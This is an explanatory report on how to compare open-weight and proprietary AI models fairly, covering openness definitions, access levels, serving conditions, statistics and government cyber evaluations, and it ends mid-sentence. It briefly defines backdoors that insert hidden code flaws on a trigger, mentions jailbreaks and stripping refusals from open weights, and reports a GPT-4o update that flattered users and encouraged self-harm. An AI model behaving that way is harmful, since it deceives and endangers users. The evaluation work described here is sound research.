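# Testing open-weight and proprietary AI models to one standard: origin, poisoning, modification and access

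## What is an open-weight model, and what is a standardised evaluation?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training, and together with the network's design they determine what the model computes. Examples include GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a proprietary model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private. Everyone else uses the model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to a hosted model and receive its answers.

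Someone choosing between open-weight and proprietary models, or regulating both, would like to give them the same test and compare the results. But the models reach a tester in different states. A downloaded model is a bare file that the tester can run, inspect and alter, though often with no record of its training data. A hosted model usually comes with its developer's filters around it, and the tester sees only its answers. The comparison matters now because the best open-weight models may be close behind the frontier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they trail it by only 6 to 12 months.

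### The parts of a release

A language model is a function that takes a text *x* and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. We can write it as *f*(*x*; θ), where *f* is the architecture (the fixed arrangement of layers and operations) and θ is the set of weights, which contains hundreds of billions of numbers in the largest models. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the function predicts its training data well. If *D* is the data and *T* is the training procedure, then θ = *T*(*D*), ignoring chance. A developer can publish any of *f*, θ, *D* and *T* and keep the rest private.

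The weights come as one or more files, which can total several hundred gigabytes. Using them also requires code that defines the architecture and inference code that loads the weights and generates text. A release can also include material on how θ was produced: the training code, the training data, the scripts that collected and cleaned the data, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Documentation ranges from a model card (a short account of intended uses, test results and known limits) to a long technical report. A licence sets out what the recipient may do with these materials, and the code, data and weights may each have a different one.

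OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but did not publish the process that produced them. Z.AI did much the same with GLM-5 under the equally permissive MIT licence. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* classifies most major downloadable releases of the past year as open-weight, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, belongs at the fully open end of the range, but its weights came out before its training data. The institute launched it on 3 September 2026, and news reports that day, including CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* and WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), described the training data as part of the release. On the model card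 for the largest version, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the developers wrote that they had released the final checkpoint and that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints would follow. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the licence in order but the data still missing. By mid-November, Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, listed the pre-training data, training logs, code and checkpoints from every stage as published. A tester who relied on the description "fully open" in September would have planned around data that was not yet public.

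So it helps to check a release part by part. The card for LLM360's *K2-V2*, an older model in the same line, makes this easy because it links separately to the report, the training code, the evaluation code and three datasets, one for each stage of training. The European Open Source AI Index's *K2* entry has separate fields for the weights and data of the base model and those of the finished model. This is useful because developers often build one model on top of another, and the two may not be equally open.

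### Where "open" begins

Openness comes in degrees, and people disagree about how open a system must be to count as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, sets a single threshold in its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must have what they need to modify it properly. An open-weight model therefore qualifies only if its developer also provides the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

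Volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and few of the well-known ones passed. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, lists Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 as passing. It lists Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral as failing, because they lacked required parts or because of their legal terms. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. The Initiative presents these results as a trial of the definition and does not certify models.

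The definition's rules on training data are contested. A developer must share the training data it can legally share and say where others can find or buy public and commercial data. It may withhold data that it cannot legally pass on, such as patient records, if it describes them in detail. Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) objects to this exception, arguing that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the model, though the post grants that data which cannot legally be shared is a real difficulty. The Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data, and that requiring developers to release all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both sides have a point about software freedom, but the critics' worry is more pressing for testing. A hospital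 model could satisfy the definition even if an outsider looking for planted material in the patient records had only the developer's description to work from.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme associated with the Linux Foundation, sorts releases by completeness instead. It covers 17 components in three cumulative classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, a model card and a data card, which summarises the training data.
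- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, along with the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, the intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

A release qualifies for a class only if the developer supplies every required component under a suitable open licence (the description of Class I makes an exception for raw training data). A model whose weights carry a licence that restricts their use therefore does not qualify even for Class III. According to the framework itself, a Class III release does not contain enough for outsiders to confirm all of a producer's claims. With a Class II release, they can rerun the producer's tests but still cannot see the training data.

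The Initiative's definition is pass or fail, and *The Model Openness Framework* warns against reading its classes as a gradient of openness, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) are slightly inaccurate when they describe both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The releases themselves do fall on a spectrum. Tse and colleagues are more accurate in writing that most frontier models called "open source" are merely open-weight, because their developers publish neither the datasets nor the training pipeline. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that document, releases open-weight models itself. In what follows, "fully open" means that the developer has published the weights, training data, training code and documentation.

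### What a tester may see

Openness describes what a developer makes available to the public. A developer can also give one tester more access under contract, without publishing anything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out terms for this kind of access, which most later work has borrowed or adapted.

With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and study outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also read the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer), calculate gradients (which show how a small change to the input or the weights would shift the output), and fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of data). Grey-box access covers the levels in between, for instance when a tester can see the probabilities of the possible next words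 but not the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people made and deployed the model: the training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues also tabulate which techniques each kind of access permits. White-box access allows every attack on their list, along with fine-tuning and the study of the network's internal mechanisms, but not evaluation of the training data or the developer's methods. A tester needs outside-the-box access for those, which does not by itself allow the tester to query the model.

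In the notation used earlier, white-box access gives a tester *f* and θ, while outside-the-box access gives *T* and *D*. Knowing θ exactly does not give the tester a record of the data that produced it. Openness about weights is therefore separate from openness about training. Anyone may download and examine a model whose developer has never disclosed its training data, and a proprietary developer may withhold its weights but show an auditor its datasets, training logs and internal test reports.

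Casper, Kolt and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside auditors of proprietary models had received black-box access plus limited documents such as model cards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, still describes wide differences in the access companies give, with some giving outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

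Testers also need to check what access labels mean, because papers use them differently. Hurel and colleagues divide access into three levels, the highest of which, "white-box", includes the training data and development records as well as the weights. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access extends to the training procedure and source code but typically not to the data. Hurel and colleagues' scheme suits the closed models to which they limit their study, since a developer can hand over everything together. It fits ordinary open-weight models poorly, because a tester has all of the weights but perhaps none of the training data or development records. The narrower definition from Casper, Kolt and colleagues avoids this problem, and this report uses it from here on.

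### What a test is a test of

A model is the trained artefact, made up of an architecture and its weights. A system is the model together with the filters, tools, standing instructions and interface that surround it for users. The same model can be used in many systems, some much safer than others. This matters for comparison because someone who tests through an API is generally testing a system, while someone who downloads the weights and runs them without these additions is testing the model. If an API refuses a request for a dangerous recipe, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and a black-box tester often cannot tell which.

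An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out how a model or system behaves. Assurance is the evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about it. The claim must be specific, because one such as "This model is safe" is too vague to support. Tests can support or refute a claim such as "This system refuses requests for help with nerve agents, including when the user disguises them", but only for the version and disguises tested.

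A standardised evaluation fixes the tasks, running conditions, scoring and reporting in advance, so that results from different models can be compared. Running conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed, are easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt per problem will report a score of about 30%. A tester who allows ten and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds will report about 97%, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. Both scores are correct, but they are not comparable. For reporting, *The Model Openness Framework* requires developers who cite a standard benchmark to give the test's name and version number, and those who devised a new benchmark to publish it in full.

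It also matters what kind of question a test is meant to settle, and three kinds recur throughout the subject. Take a model that writes software:

- A capability test measures what the model can do. The tester might ask it to break into a practice computer through a known flaw, with the safeguards switched off as far as possible, and record how often it succeeds.
- A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold. The tester makes the same request of the protected product, then tries jailbreaks, which are prompts devised to get round a refusal.
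- A security test looks for ways in which somebody could have compromised the model or could turn it against its user. The tester might check whether the model slips a hidden flaw into its code whenever a certain company's name appears in the request. Hidden behaviour of this sort, which appears only in the presence of a trigger, is called a backdoor.

A good result on one of these tests does not replace the others. A model can refuse every harmful request and still carry a backdoor, and a weak model with no safeguards may pose little danger. Governments have begun to order the third kind of test specifically. Hurel and colleagues note that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has a mandate to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

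### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing the weights alters the tester's position in four respects.

| | Proprietary model, tested through an API | Open-weight model, tested from a download |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the copy tested | The developer holds the copy and can change or withdraw it between tests | The tester holds a fixed file and can rerun the test on the same weights |
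| Visibility of use | The developer can check who its customers are and monitor for misuse | Nobody has a central view of what people do with their copies |
| Ability to modify | Outsiders can change the model only as far as the service permits | Anyone with the skill and hardware can fine-tune the model or discard its filters |
| Ability to recall | The developer can patch the model or withdraw it from service | Existing copies stay in circulation, and a fix reaches only those who install it |

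The top row favours testers of open-weight models, who can give a colleague the identical file for a second opinion. The other three make the result harder to rely on after testing, because the tested copy is only one of many and the developer can no longer track the rest. Tse and colleagues point out that modification is limited in practice because fine-tuning the very largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

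A developer can recall a proprietary model after release, but not an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a proprietary model, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which according to Casper and colleagues was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* sums this up as "no undo button". When a test uncovers a serious fault in a hosted model, the developer can repair it for everyone who uses it. A test of an open-weight model can prevent harm only if it finds the fault before release, because afterwards the tester can do little more than warn people.

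## Can open and proprietary models be given the same test?

A tester can put the same questions to an open-weight model and a proprietary one and mark the answers in the same way. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, does this routinely. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a single suite of nine evaluations, each repeated a fixed number of times. Test conditions are harder to equalise: which copy of the model answers, whose computers it runs on, what settings it uses and what filters surround it. A difference in any of these can shift a score by as much as the gap between the models that the tester hopes to measure.

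Some of these conditions should not be equal anyway. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) to always use the same scoring, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. Evaluators comparing how two models handle a particular prompt should give both models that prompt. If they want to know the most each model can do, they should look for the prompt and settings that suit each one, a search known as elicitation, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its abilities.

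### Fixing the conditions

The tester first has to choose between testing models and testing systems. The easiest comparison is between an open-weight model on its own and a proprietary product, but it cannot show which developer trained its model more carefully, because the product's filters may have blocked some of the requests.

A tester can compare bare models only if the proprietary developer removes its safeguards. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently reduce or remove them for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but most outside testers cannot count on that. Comparing systems requires the tester to build one around the open-weight model, so the result depends partly on which filter the tester chooses. Anka Reuel, a doctoral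 candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result.

A tester can easily identify the version of a downloaded model by computing a hash, a short string derived from the contents of the file, and publishing it with the results. Anyone whose copy gives the same hash almost certainly has the same weights, since altering a single number would change the string. A hosted model has only a name, and its developer can retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions or replace a filter without changing that name. Two people who tested GPT-4o on different days in late April 2025 could have tested different versions. A careful tester therefore records the dates as well as the name, and repeats some early questions at the end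 to see whether the answers have changed.

Serving (the hardware and software that run the model) favours the proprietary side, at least for convenience. The developer of a proprietary model chooses the set-up and has every reason to make it work. With an open-weight model, the tester or a hosting company has to make several choices:

- Numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits, makes the model cheaper to run but changes its answers somewhat.
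- The chat template, which is the fixed markup that separates the user's text from the model's own. A model that receives the wrong template may ramble or ignore instructions, and look less capable than it is.
- The context limit, or the amount of text the model can take in at once. A host that sets it low will cut off long documents.

The Network warns that mistakes here are a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves, and that averages may not reveal them. It recommends trying a few questions first and investigating any large difference from the developer's scores or other published results. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to notice when the developer's score was too high. A tester who gets a lower score than the developer will look for a fault in the set-up, while one who gets the same score will probably stop looking.

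Sampling settings control how the model picks each next token. The main one is temperature, *T*. If the model gives token *i* a score *zᵢ*, it picks that token with probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), so at a low temperature it chooses mostly among the few highest-scoring tokens. Someone running downloaded weights can set *T* to anything, while a hosted service may allow only a narrower range or not let users set it at all. Even at a temperature of zero, a hosted model's output is not fully repeatable because, as the Network points out, how the host batches requests can change it.

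Choosing every model's settings by the same rule is often better than giving every model identical settings. Artificial Analysis's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* specifies the temperature the developer recommends, or 0.6 for reasoning models without a recommendation, and the highest reasoning mode available. Two models may then run at different temperatures, but each runs roughly as its developer intended.

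Reasoning effort is harder to equalise. Many current models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and more working generally gives better results at higher cost. One developer's "high" setting may allow many times more working than another's, so selecting "high" for both does little to equalise them. A token budget gives the tester firmer control. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary of draft NIST guidance, gives the example of a cap of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's combined input and output. The tester must also give both models the same tools, such as web search or a place to run code, or report that one product came with tools the other lacked.

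Refusals lower capability scores because a refused question usually counts as a wrong answer. Suppose a model could correctly answer 70% of 500 chemistry questions but refuses 50 of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It then scores 63%. A tester might compare it with a less cautious model that scores 65% and wrongly conclude that the second model knows more chemistry. Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully fix this, because refusals tend to cluster on particular topics, so the remaining questions make up a different test. The Network knows of no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and recommends checking the logs for them. It also asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off and to describe any jailbreaks they used. With an open-weight model, the tester can also train the refusals away.

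### When the same open model gives different answers

Many people who test an open-weight model never download it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so testers rent access from a hosting company and use the model through an API, as they would a proprietary one. They usually assume that the host is running the developer's weights unaltered.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check this. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the reference weights produce the completion *y* to a prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the hosted service. The tester cannot see *Q*, but can draw samples from it and check whether they and samples from *P* could plausibly have come from one distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

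The method needs a measure of how alike two completions are. Gao and colleagues tried several and had most success with a simple one, which counts the positions at which the two texts have the same token. For each prompt they then calculated a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = (average similarity within *P*'s samples) + (average similarity within *Q*'s samples) − 2 × (average similarity between a *P* sample and a *Q* sample)

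Suppose two completions from the reference model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two from the service. If a completion from the model and one from the service also match at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6 (leaving out a scaling factor), and the service probably differs from the reference model. The tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of completions drawn from the reference model to find out how large a distance chance alone would produce.

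Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves. They took 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens and drew an average of 10 samples per prompt. Across quantised and watermarked versions, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would detect a real difference about three times in four. It could usually detect fine-tuning too, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

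They then audited 31 endpoints (hosted copies, each with its own address) of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Since hosts commonly use 16-bit weights, an endpoint counted as different only if its output differed from that of the reference weights at both 16 and 32 bits. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed.

| Hosting company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
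| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure AI Studio | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together.ai | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies, Fireworks AI and Together.ai, had disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. Together.ai passed every test, and Liang is one of its co-founders. Gao and colleagues declare this connection and say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication. Each audit cost under a dollar, which is cheap enough for others to repeat.

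A different distribution is not necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed, so a tester who finds a discrepancy still has to measure its effect on the score. A pass also doesn't prove that the host is running the right weights, because the test may miss a small change and covers only the prompts used.

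The 2024 figures are weak evidence about those companies today, but the problem has persisted. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about inconsistent results from hosted copies of one open-weight model, and concluded that even knowing a host's quantisation may not be enough to predict performance. He partly blames AI labs, most of which leave quantisation and format conversion to others. Artificial Analysis now has an index that compares endpoints, with settings held constant "so that differences reflect the endpoint, not the harness".

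Proprietary models can also be misrepresented. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports model equality tests on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models, using the official API as the reference. On both a mathematics and a science benchmark, one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically distinct from those of the real models. This test can catch a dishonest reseller, but nobody outside OpenAI can apply the same check to OpenAI, because the reference weights are private. Outsiders can only compare the official service's output with samples of its earlier output. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights and compare a service's output with the results.

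### How big a difference counts

Suppose a proprietary model answers 62% of 500 questions correctly and an open-weight model, tested through a hosting company, answers 58%. Is the proprietary model better?

Treat the questions as a random sample from all those the tester might have asked. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions, which measures how far it would typically vary from one sample to another, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That comes to about 2.2 percentage points for each model. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

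√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.58 × 0.42/500) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true difference could be anything from 2 points in the open-weight model's favour to 10 points against it. The test has not established which is better. For a 4-point gap to clear the usual threshold, the tester would need about 1,150 questions.

The calculation wastes some information, though, because both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model and some are easy for every model, and neither sort helps to separate the two. In a paired analysis, the tester looks at the questions on which the models disagreed. Suppose the full results were as follows:

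| | Open-weight model right | Open-weight model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model right | 260 | 50 |
| Proprietary model wrong | 30 | 160 |

The scores are still 62% and 58%, but now suppose that only 80 questions were answered correctly by one model and not the other. The proprietary model got 50 of these right (*b*) and the open model got 30 (*c*). The standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero. If the models had instead differed on 240 questions, with the proprietary model right on 130 and the open model on 110, the paired standard error would again have been 3.1 points and the result would have remained inconclusive. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two percentages alone, so testers should publish the results question by question.

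Pairing does not correct for errors caused by the host. If low precision or a faulty template lowered the open-weight model's score by 5 points, the model would have scored 63% when properly served, and the order would reverse. The paired analysis would still show the proprietary model clearly ahead. A larger test would make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong number. A tester should therefore check the endpoint against the reference weights or run the model on a second host before worrying about sample size.

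Elicitation also leaves fewer questions for measuring performance. The Network advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one part of a test and report results only from another. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for reporting as a starting point, which is 100 to 150 questions in a 500-question test. With 125, the unpaired standard error in the example doubles to 6.2 points. The Network stresses that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. Still, a tester with a small set may have to choose between eliciting each model's best performance and measuring it precisely.

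Better statistics can recover part of the loss. In a 2026 publication, AI 800-3, NIST fitted generalised linear mixed models, a family of regression models, to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. It does not correct for a badly served model either.

### Who sees the questions

A test loses much of its value if developers can train on its questions. A tester who downloads a model's weights can run the whole test offline, where no one else can see it. Testing a proprietary service sends every question to the developer's servers. The tester keeps the answer key, but a developer with capable staff could work out the answers.

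Testers increasingly rely on private questions. In version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' index, five of the nine evaluations are private, and they carry 60% of the weight. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, since renamed CAISSI. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the data is held out so that governments can trust the results, because models overfit to widely distributed tests. But "private" here only means unpublished, and a tester who puts a private question to a proprietary model over an ordinary API has still shown it to the developer.

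The usual remedy is a contract in which the developer promises not to inspect the questions or train on them, often with a limit on how long it can keep them. Outsiders can rarely verify whether it does what it promised. Retention limits also conflict with monitoring for misuse, because a developer watching for questions about nerve agents has good reason to keep the same prompts that a test of dangerous knowledge contains.

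Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read, offer a technical alternative. In principle, the developer can load the model's weights and the tester can load the questions, and only the scores come out. CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards. The developer and tester must still trust whoever made the hardware, and researchers occasionally find flaws in such hardware. The developer must also consent, so enclaves suit a planned audit better than a surprise inspection.

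A third party can also act as an intermediary between the two. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 scheme in which NIST runs models on blind datasets in a sequestered environment. Outside experts supply the data, developers supply the models, and NIST promises that nobody will use the data for training. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary and open to any model that can comply with the programme's API. How much secrecy this provides for a proprietary model depends on where the model runs. If it runs on NIST's machines, the developer has to hand over its weights. If it runs on the developer's own servers, NIST has to send the questions there and again rely on the developer's promise not to misuse them.

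Testers can keep their questions secret more easily with open-weight models, unless they rent a hosted copy, which lets the hosting company see the questions. That company is often not the developer and so has less use for the questions, but a tester who needs strict secrecy has to pay for hardware to run the model on.

### Leaderboards and private trials

On public leaderboards, some developers also get more practice than others. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. Everyone faces the same kind of test, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that a handful of companies could privately try several variants before a release and withdraw scores they did not like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

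Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. With 27 such variants, the highest score will be, on average, about two standard errors above their true level. On the 500-question test described earlier, that is more than 4 points, enough to explain the whole gap between the two models.

Testing many variants privately and releasing the best is good engineering, but the votes used to select a variant shouldn't also determine its leaderboard score, even if every developer may do the same. The developer can choose a variant using one set of votes, and the leaderboard can then rank it using a fresh set. Publishing the number of variants each developer tried would also help readers discount the scores accordingly.

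Access to data was unequal too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. In the paper's experiments, even limited additional Arena data produced relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, but this test set's prompts are so similar to the training data that the gains reveal little about general ability. The disparity in data favoured proprietary developers over open ones, but the private trials were not limited to proprietary models, since Meta planned Llama 4 as an open-weight release.

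### What the standards ask for

No published standard yet gives a full common protocol for testing open-weight and proprietary models. The closest American document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary guidance covers both models and agent systems, and explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The Network based its own guidance on this document and was still citing the initial draft in July 2026.

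Two testers who followed either text could still get different results. The Network handles the difference between bare models and hosted systems mainly through disclosure. It says evaluators should record the model version, provider, inference settings, prompt templates and state of the safeguards, and keep full logs. Readers can then see that two results came from different conditions, but may not be able to correct for the difference. The guidance also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps a human user. NIST published a separate draft on this last subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February.

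Some of NIST's other work favours tailored tests over a single one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to design their own evaluations. A hospital choosing a model may well learn more from a test built around its own records than from a general benchmark, but it will find it harder to compare its results with anybody else's.

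MLCommons, an industry consortium, distinguishes models from systems most clearly. In its AILuminate safety benchmark, the tester sends a set of prompts to a "system under test", and specialised evaluator models judge which responses violate a written standard. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the share of violations determines a grade from Poor to Excellent, generally relative to the safety of two reference systems. The prompts and grading are the same for everyone, but MLCommons lists results separately for "AI Systems", which may include guardrails and filters, and "Bare Models", which are tested on their own. Mistral Large with an added output filter is listed as a system, with the grade Very Good.

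This is a workable answer for safety tests, and other testers could easily copy it. But it leaves a gap where buyers most need a comparison, because a proprietary developer that never offers its model without filters will appear only among the systems. MLCommons' draft benchmark for jailbreak resistance has the opposite gap, since it focuses on open-weight models during development and removes their names from the results.

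## What have tests of both kinds found?

Government institutes have published the most thorough comparisons of open-weight and proprietary models, partly because proprietary developers will switch off some filters for these institutes. CAISI published its first report, on the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek, in September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first analysis of the gap between the two kinds of model in July 2026. By the institutes' estimates, the strongest open-weight models of 2026 trail the strongest proprietary ones by roughly four to eight months. The open-weight models also refuse fewer dangerous requests.

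The results of capability, safeguard and security tests can differ widely for a single model, though news coverage often merges them. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could make GLM-5.2 act against its own user, but the model never refused to work on exploits for browser flaws.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In its first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 public and private benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's API. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises,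 GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and expressed the gap as a length of time. To do this it borrowed item response theory from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *aᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *dⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*aᵢ* − *dⱼ*)))

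CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The lag is the roughly eight months between the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro and that of GPT-5, the OpenAI model it performed most like.

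DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. It had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and the model did worst on several that DeepSeek had left out of its report. There was a similar gap for GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026 and placed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model fell well short of even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

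| Benchmark (score, %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: science questions, public | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: mathematics, public | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repair, public | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench: program conversion, private | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 |
| ExploitBench: browser exploits, public | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 |

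The open-weight models nearly match the proprietary ones on the public science and mathematics questions but fall far behind on PortBench. This may be partly because developers tune their models to well-known tests. But the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public, so open-weight models may also struggle with long tasks. Outsiders can't settle this for PortBench because they can't see its questions. American developers may have had a small advantage on PortBench, since CAISI sent prompts to their models through cloud APIs but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. Nobody has shown that any developer exploited this.

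To serve GLM-5.2 properly, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them at the 8-bit precision that Z.AI seems to use, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores before starting. The model's ExploitBench score still varied, from 21% in this assessment to 24% in another that CAISI published the same month.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only cyber skills, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

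UK AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack through a long series of steps. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

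These estimates and two later ones for GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August, are close but not identical:

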